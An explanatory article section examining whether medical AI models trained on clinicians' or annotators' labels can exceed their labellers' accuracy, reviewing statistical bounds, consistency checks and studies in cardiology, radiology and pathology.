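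Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on a task with known answers. Ten annotators named the most common shape in each of 100 computer-generated images. On average, they were right 54.2 per cent of the time, rising to 58.6 per cent on images that another annotator had got right, as the first assumption requires. When the majority was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9 per cent of the time and the stronger one 89.5 per cent, so the second assumption also held. But these models had been trained on generated images, apparently with correct labels, and counted the shapes they detected to find their answers. They had no opportunity to learn the annotators' mistakes, so the test provides little evidence about models that could learn such mistakes.

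They then applied the method to published results on two collections of English text. One task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews into two or five categories, and three annotators had labelled each review. The other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and five annotators had labelled each pair. The models all date from 2020 or earlier. The next table includes the limit that needs no assumption, calculated from the agreement rates.

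| Task | Square-root limit for annotators (%) | Limit proved by Xu and colleagues (%) | Limit without assumptions (%) | Best model's agreement with the combined label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five categories | 66.0 | 79.0 | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment, two categories | 93.9 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Relation between sentences | 87.9 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.9 |

The best models exceeded all three limits on two of the tasks. Xu and colleagues also calculated their confidence that the lead wasn't due to the choice of test examples. For the sentence task, with 10,000 examples, it was above 99.9 per cent. For two-category sentiment, with 1,821 examples, it was only 47 or 62 per cent, depending on how they divided the margin for error between the two limits. These figures don't account for the possibility that an assumption is false.

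That possibility matters less if the target is the verdict of a very large panel of readers, as it might be for the sentiment of a review. When a majority of three readers differs from the large panel by chance, a model trained on thousands of reviews might match the panel's verdict more than half the time. The second assumption is therefore fairly plausible for reviews, but much less so for tumours, where most radiologists can be wrong.

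Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few correct labels wherever possible to check the assumptions. These labels would be most useful where the model and the annotators agree, because mistakes they share would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Checking a model against itself

Some errors can be detected without a reference. If a model labels a mole benign in a photograph and malignant in the same photograph rotated, one of the labels must be wrong. Regnault used the same reasoning when he rejected mercury thermometers whose readings disagreed.

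Such a check also gives an upper limit on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model changes its answer for 24 per cent of photographs when they are rotated. At least one of the two answers is wrong each time, so at least 12 per cent of its answers across the original and rotated photographs are wrong, and its accuracy on the combined set is at most 88 per cent. If dermatologists are known to be 90 per cent accurate on the same set, the model is less accurate than they are.

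For measurements, two readings a and b of the same quantity have an average squared error of at least

(a − b)²/4

because the best possible case is that the true value lies halfway between them. If a model measures a tumour as 20 mm in one image and 24 mm in a rotated copy, its mean squared error for that tumour is at least 4 mm².

Experts can take the same test. If a dermatologist reads a set of photographs twice and changes the diagnosis for 20 per cent of them, at least 10 per cent of the diagnoses across both readings are wrong, whatever the correct diagnoses are. The test is useful when a hospital has only one expert and so can't measure agreement between experts.

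Other checks use relations that must hold between different answers. A patient's probability of surviving five years can't exceed the probability of surviving two, and the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive diagnoses must add to 1. Whoever designs a check needs to know that the relation holds. Rotating a photograph of a mole doesn't change the diagnosis, but mirroring a chest X-ray can, because the heart then appears on the wrong side, which is a sign of a rare condition.

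Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A model that calls every mole benign is perfectly consistent but misses every melanoma. Engineers can also make a model consistent by training it on rotated copies of each photograph, all with the same label. If a dermatologist mislabelled the original, the model learns the same mistake for every copy.

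## Have models trained on doctors' readings proved more accurate than doctors?

Several models that learned from clinicians' readings have scored higher than clinicians. In many of these studies, the researchers compared the model with people other than those who labelled its training data, so the results don't show that it was more accurate than its labellers. In some of the largest studies, the model outperformed technicians but wasn't compared with doctors' routine readings. Interpreting such a result requires knowing what the model learned from, what the researchers judged it against and whom they compared it with.

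For example, suppose one model learns to recognise cancer with biopsy results as its labels, another learns with radiologists' reports as its labels, and both turn out to be more accurate than radiologists. Nobody has shown that the first model is more accurate than its reference, the biopsy. The second model is more accurate than its reference, provided that the radiologists in the test were as good as those who wrote the reports. Only the second result contradicts the claim that a fitted method can't be more accurate than its reference.

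### Recent tests

Some patients wear a heart monitor for days or weeks, and a technician usually analyses the recording before a doctor sees the findings. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a commercial model, DeepRhythmAI, could do the technicians' part. The researchers ran it on recordings from 14,606 patients, which 167 technicians had already analysed as part of normal care. Seventeen panels of three, each including at least two cardiologists, then labelled 5,235 short strips from the recordings without seeing the model's or the technicians' conclusions.

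| Serious rhythm disturbances | Model (%) | Technicians (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6 | 80.3 |
| Specificity | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 71.3 | 82.7 |
| Share of all cases classified correctly | 98.1 | 98.4 |

The model missed a serious disturbance in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. But the technicians classified slightly more cases correctly overall, because serious disturbances were uncommon and the model raised more false alarms. A missed disturbance can be much more harmful than a false alarm, so a hospital might still prefer the model.

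Flagging disturbances more readily catches more of them but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity alone doesn't show better judgement. On the F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake, the model did better than the technicians for supraventricular tachycardia, a type of fast rhythm (0.82 against 0.64). It did worse for ventricular tachycardia, which starts in the heart's lower chambers (0.43 against 0.66), and only 27 per cent of its alarms for this rhythm were correct.

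The strips came from events that the model or the technicians had flagged, so the study could not count a disturbance that both had missed. As with discrepant analysis, this makes both look more sensitive than they are but doesn't change which one caught more. The technicians also had each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which the model did not. Johnson and colleagues describe the training data, including 60,549 short strips used for fine-tuning, but don't say who labelled them. The study therefore shows that the model was more sensitive than technicians, but not that it was more accurate than its own reference.

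For heart measurements, a different kind of comparison gives stronger evidence. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, an August 2026 review, describes a test in which a model measured 23 quantities in 602 ultrasound examinations. The model disagreed less with each of three human readers than the readers disagreed among themselves. Two readers whose random errors are independent and equally large differ by √2 times one reader's error. By the test given earlier for laboratory readings, a model that differs from a reader by less than that is more accurate than a single reader, provided its errors are independent of the reader's random errors. This holds even if the model has learned a bias from all the readers.

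*Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* (2025) tested a model trained on one annotator's markings to find multiple sclerosis lesions in the outer layer of the brain. The model's median F1 score was 0.615 against that annotator and 0.667 against an expert consensus. This would be expected if the model had averaged out some of the annotator's slips, but it doesn't show that the model was more accurate than the annotator, whose own markings might match the consensus even better. The evidence is also statistically weak, since the difference was just significant for two versions of the model (p = 0.04) and not significant for a third (p = 0.21).

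Small test sets can make a model look much better than it is. *Convolutional automatic identification of B-lines and interstitial syndrome in lung ultrasound images*, published in January 2026, compared models with two experts on 16 video clips. The best models classified all 16 correctly, while one expert got 12 right and the other 14. If a model and the second expert were equally accurate and disagreed on two clips, one or the other would be right on both clips in half of such tests. A perfect score on 16 clips is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80 per cent.

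### Four older studies

Older studies judged models in a wider variety of ways. Besides their experiment with mislabelled digits, Guan and colleagues used real grades of retinal photographs. *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors* (Mitchell, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that outlines tumours. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested one that measures the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) checked a model's grades against later deaths.

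| Study | What the model learned from | What it was judged against | Whom it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Grades from ophthalmologists and trainees | Adjudicated grades from three retina specialists | Nobody, only other models |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Technicians' outlines | Blind scores from 20 neuroradiologists | Technicians |
| He and colleagues | Heart ultrasound videos from another hospital | Cardiologists' readings | Sonographers, who make the initial measurements |
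| Wulczyn and colleagues | Pathologists' labels for small areas of tissue, then deaths | Deaths from prostate cancer | Pathologists' original reports |

### Diabetic eye disease

In the study by Guan and colleagues, two graders gave the same photograph the same grade on a five-point scale only 55.4 per cent of the time. A grader who looked at a photograph again later gave it the same grade 70.7 per cent of the time.

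Guan and colleagues trained a standard network to predict the average of the grades that each photograph had received. They trained a second version to predict the doctors' grades separately, with one output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others combined. For a new photograph, this version averaged its 31 predictions. A third version gave some doctors' predicted grades more weight than others. The researchers set these weights without extra labels. For each training photograph, they combined the predicted grades of doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights until the result matched the grades from those who had.

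| Model | Error against adjudicated grades (%) |
|---|---|
| Predicts the average grade | 23.83 |
| Predicts each doctor, then takes a plain average | 21.86 |
| Predicts each doctor, then takes a weighted average | 20.58 |

The test used 3,547 photographs graded by doctors who had not contributed to training. The results show that keeping track of which doctor gave each label helps. But the paper doesn't compare any model with individual doctors, so it can't directly show that a model was more accurate than they were.

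The agreement rate allows a rough comparison. A group's average error rate is at least half its rate of disagreement, so graders who disagree on 44.6 per cent of photographs must be wrong on at least 22.3 per cent on average. If graders disagreed as often on the test photographs, the weighted model's error of 20.58 per cent would be lower than the average grader's, but the simplest model's 23.83 per cent might not be. However, the test photographs could be easier or harder to grade, so the agreement rate may not apply to them. Krause and colleagues compared a similar model with individual doctors and found it only about as good as the doctors.

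### Outlining brain tumours

Mitchell and colleagues come closest to directly testing a model against the people who labelled its training data. Technicians had outlined the tumours in 741 brain scans, and the researchers trained the model on 641 of these and kept the other 100 for testing. Twenty neuroradiologists each viewed 20 scans with the technician's and the model's outlines side by side, without knowing which was which. They scored each outline from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the tumour visible in the scan. The model's mean score was 7.31 and the technicians' was 6.97.

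The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00007), though the 400 comparisons aren't entirely independent because four neuroradiologists scored each scan. An ordinary test would have missed the model's advantage. The usual one, the Dice coefficient, measures the overlap between two outlines, with 1 being a perfect match. The model scored 0.87 against the technicians' outlines, but this score is lowered wherever the model correctly departs from a technician's mistake.

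Some of the technicians' mistakes were the kind a model would average out. In one scan, a technician left out the bright core of the tumour. In another, the technician marked bright areas next to the brain's fluid-filled spaces, though such areas usually have nothing to do with a tumour. The model made neither mistake, but in a different scan it missed large parts of a tumour that the technician had found. In Moffitt Cancer Center's *Can Artificial Intelligence Outperform Humans?*, Mitchell explained the overall result by saying that AI can "see through mistakes made by humans and learn to ignore them."

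The comparison may be slightly unfair to individual technicians. When two technicians outlined the same scan, the researchers kept only the area that both marked, which tends to make the outline too small. But they prepared the training outlines the same way, so the model still outperformed the kind of label it learned from.

The study doesn't show that the model was more accurate than doctors, because the doctors judged the outlines but didn't draw any. It also doesn't show how close the model came to the tumour's actual edge. As Mitchell said of these tumours, "Nobody really knows where the border is." If the same feature of the scans misled both the neuroradiologists and the model, the error would not show up in the scores.

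### Measuring the heart

He and colleagues randomly assigned 3,495 heart ultrasound examinations to be measured first by either the model or a sonographer. A cardiologist then reviewed the measurement without being told its source, and could change it. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32.3 per cent of the examinations, guessed wrongly for 24.2 per cent and were unsure about the rest.

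| | Model first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the measurement by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average difference between the cardiologist's final figure and an earlier cardiologist's figure | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |

The number of changes is a weak measure of accuracy because people tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen, which He and colleagues call an anchoring effect. The final figures differed by only about 3 or 4 points on average from the initial ones, but by 6 or 7 from the earlier cardiologists' figures.

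The comparison with the earlier figures is more informative, because a cardiologist had produced those for the patient's care before the trial began. It suggests that the model gave cardiologists a better starting point than sonographers did. But this comparison measures the model and a cardiologist working together, and the trial didn't compare the model with a cardiologist working alone. The trial also couldn't test the model against the people who labelled its training data, because the 144,184 training videos came from a different hospital.

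### Prostate cancer and later deaths

Pathologists grade prostate cancer under a microscope by the patterns its cells form. According to Wulczyn and colleagues, pathologists disagree about the grade in 30 to 50 per cent of cases. Their model learned to recognise the patterns from 112 million small image areas that pathologists had labelled, then measured what percentage of each patient's tumour showed each pattern.

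The researchers tested it on 1,517 men whose prostates had been removed at an Austrian hospital, 53 of whom later died of the cancer. They measured performance with the C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher risk score. The index is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.87 and the grades in the original pathology reports scored 0.79. With so few deaths, the difference of 0.08 is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15).

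Deaths are an independent measure of accuracy, so neither the model nor the pathologists could appear more accurate by repeating a mistake they shared. Pathologists had placed 436 men in the three highest of five grades. The model put 181 of these men in its two lowest risk groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer.

The model had an advantage over the pathologists because the researchers used the patients' deaths to fit the two weights that turned its percentages into a risk score. They scored each patient using weights fitted to the other patients. This advantage probably explains little of the result, because a version that converted the percentages directly into ordinary grades gave similar results. The model's continuous score also distinguished more finely between patients than five grades can, but when the researchers divided it into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists'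 grades, the C-index fell only to 0.85.

It would be fairer to say that the model beat routine pathology reports than that it beat pathologists in general. Specialists in this kind of cancer grade more consistently and predict outcomes better than other pathologists, and the study didn't compare the model with them. The grading rules also changed during the years the reports covered, which may have made the pathologists look worse. The study shows that the model was more accurate than some experts, but it didn't include a comparison with the pathologists who had labelled the training images, so we don't know whether the model was more accurate than them too.

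### When the model has better labels than the doctors

A model can also beat doctors because its training labels are better than their readings. *Deep learning-based prediction of HER2 status from breast diffusion-weighted MRI*, published in October 2026, describes one such model, which learned to predict a laboratory test result from a scan. The test checks a sample of a breast tumour for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The model was right for 84 per cent of 44 patients from outside the training data, while two clinical experts were right for 57 and 61 per cent.

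Half of those patients were HER2-positive, so the experts did little better than guessing. This is unsurprising because doctors normally learn HER2 status from the tissue and have little reason to learn to recognize it in a scan. The model did much better than the experts but scored 16 points below the tissue test, which was right in every case by definition because it was the model's reference.

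For other models, the reference is what later happened to the patient. *Neurologists-level interpretable CT-based deep neural network for prediction of hemorrhagic transformation*, from January 2026, describes a model that predicts from a scan whether patients whose stroke was caused by a blocked artery will later bleed into the damaged part of the brain. Its accuracy was 74.5 per cent, compared with an average of 60.4 per cent for neurology specialists. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of the bleeds, compared with 45 per cent for the specialists. Because the model learned from whether patients bled rather than from specialists' opinions, its training did not teach it to copy the specialists' mistakes.

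Patients can supply the labels too. Allegretto (2023), in *SIIM*, reports on a conference talk by Ziad Obermeyer, who co-led a study of knee X-rays published in 2021. Some racial groups report more knee pain than others, and radiologists' standard severity grades explained only 9 per cent of this difference. An algorithm trained on patients' own pain reports explained 43 per cent. Obermeyer's team concluded that underserved patients have causes of pain inside the knee that the standard grades miss.

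The radiologists in the knee study applied a standard scale, perhaps correctly, and were not trying to predict pain. The algorithm did better mainly because it was trained to predict pain, which was what the researchers wanted to know. The study is therefore an example of a construct gap more than of inaccurate experts. The algorithm was still judged against patients' own reports of pain, so the study can't show that its predictions were more accurate than those reports.

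Models in pathology can also be trained on either experts' labels or patients' outcomes. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a 2024 review, argues that models should learn from patients' long-term outcomes instead of pathologists' grades, because tissue contains information that the grading system leaves out. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a new grading system developed with AI. Its four risk groups reportedly predicted long-term outcomes after surgery better than the five existing grades did. A pathologist who applied the existing grades perfectly would still predict outcomes less accurately than such a system, because its advantage comes from how the grades are defined.

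### When the advantage disappears

Some models trained to do a doctor's task do it worse than doctors. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025) tested a model that outlines the prostate region and nearby organs so that radiation can be aimed at the tumour. The next table again uses the Dice coefficient to show the overlap with reference outlines for 25 patients.

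| Who drew the outline | Target area | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Oncologist alone | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Same oncologist, correcting the model's outline | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The model outlined the bladder as well as the oncologist did but was clearly worse on the target area and the rectum. The oncologist also did worse on both when starting from the model's outline than when starting from scratch. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output. In the ejection fraction trial, the same tendency helped because the model's figure was a good starting point. Part of the outlining model's shortfall may be a difference in drawing style if the reference outlines followed one hospital's habits.

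A model can also fail on scans unlike those it learned from. *An optimal brain tumor segmentation algorithm for clinical MRI dataset* tested DeepMedic, the type of network Mitchell and colleagues used, on low-resolution scans with gaps between the slices. It found that the network had to be retrained before it could be used on a new collection of scans, and that retraining on a small number of scans gave poor results. Mitchell and colleagues chose their 100 test scans at random from the same collection as the training scans. That collection included scans from several hospitals over 26 years, but their result doesn't show how the model would do at a hospital whose scans weren't in the collection.

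Other models have kept their advantage elsewhere. The ejection fraction model was trained on videos from Stanford and tested at a hospital in Los Angeles. When the images were good, cardiologists changed its figures by 1.5 points less on average than they changed the sonographers', but when the images were poor, there was practically no difference. In *A deep learning-based computer-aided diagnosis system for detecting atypical endometrial hyperplasia* (2025), a model that looks for cancer and precancerous changes in the womb was 94.1 per cent accurate on one test set and 93.3 per cent on another, while experienced doctors averaged 87.0 and 80.2 per cent.

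Mistakes that a model inherits from doctors are harder to find than a drop in accuracy, because a study can detect them only if its reference labels don't contain the same mistakes. A network that Hannun and colleagues built to recognise heart rhythms shows signs of such mistakes. According to *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, it learned from 91,232 recordings and achieved an F1 score of 0.837, compared with an average of 0.780 for cardiologists. But *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, a 2025 review, reports that the network's mistakes closely resembled the cardiologists'.

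The resemblance could mean that the network learned mistakes from its labels, or just that some recordings are ambiguous for anyone. The test can't show which, because cardiologists also chose the reference answers.

### How much of the gain is consistency?

A model gives the same answer every time it is given the same image, so it could outperform people just by being more consistent. The eye grades give a rough idea of the possible gain. Graders disagreed with their own earlier grade 29.3 per cent of the time, and two graders disagreed with each other 44.6 per cent of the time. If all graders had the same habits, two of them would disagree no more often than one grader does on a second look, so about two thirds of the disagreement (29.3/44.6) would remain, assuming that the two figures come from similar photographs. The rest comes from differences between graders, which a model trained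 on many of them can also average out.

The ejection fraction trial allows a similar estimate. Squaring the average difference between the final and earlier figures and adding the variance gives an average squared difference of about 75 when the model made the first assessment and about 90 when a sonographer did. If the earlier figures and the sonographer group's final figures had independent errors of the same size, each would have contributed 45 to the 90. Subtracting 45 from 75 leaves 30 for the model group's final figures, so their squared error would be about a third smaller than the sonographer group's. This is an improvement in precision, and the trial couldn't have detected a bias that the model shared with all the cardiologists.

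In the heart monitor study, the technicians did worse relative to the model on longer recordings. They were 7.8 times as likely as the model to miss a serious disturbance in recordings of one or two days, and 17.9 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more, although the confidence intervals overlap. Tiredness and time pressure could explain this pattern.

A model can be consistent without being more accurate than doctors, as the liver disease grading tool AIM-MASH shows. *Digital Pathology Tailored for Assessment of Liver Biopsies* says that such tools learn from images annotated by pathologists and that AIM-MASH outperformed expert pathologists. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (2024) reports only a small advantage. The tool gave identical results every time, but it agreed with the experts' consensus on 82 per cent of disease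 scores, compared with 81 per cent for the average pathologist. For scarring, the figures were 97 and 96 per cent.

Pathologists are much less consistent than the tool. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a 2025 review, gives a kappa of 0.72 for pathologists who scored the fat in the same liver sample twice. The tool had no such inconsistency but still did no better than the average pathologist, so it must have made more mistakes of other kinds. When pathologists used the tool as an aid, their scores for inflammation and swollen cells were more accurate than unaided scores, while their scores for fat and scarring were shown only to be no worse.

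Combining several doctors' opinions also removes much of their inconsistency. In the study by Krause and colleagues, a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists did better than the model. A model that beats individual doctors may therefore be no better than a small panel, though it would cost much less.

The stroke model was more accurate than the specialists because it judged the scans differently, not only more consistently. It had learned to do so from the bleeds themselves. The specialists agreed with one another on 61 to 87 per cent of patients, but with the model on only 51 to 59 per cent. If the model were just a more consistent version of the specialists, it would have agreed with each of them at least as often as they agreed with one another, as the heart ultrasound model did with its three readers.
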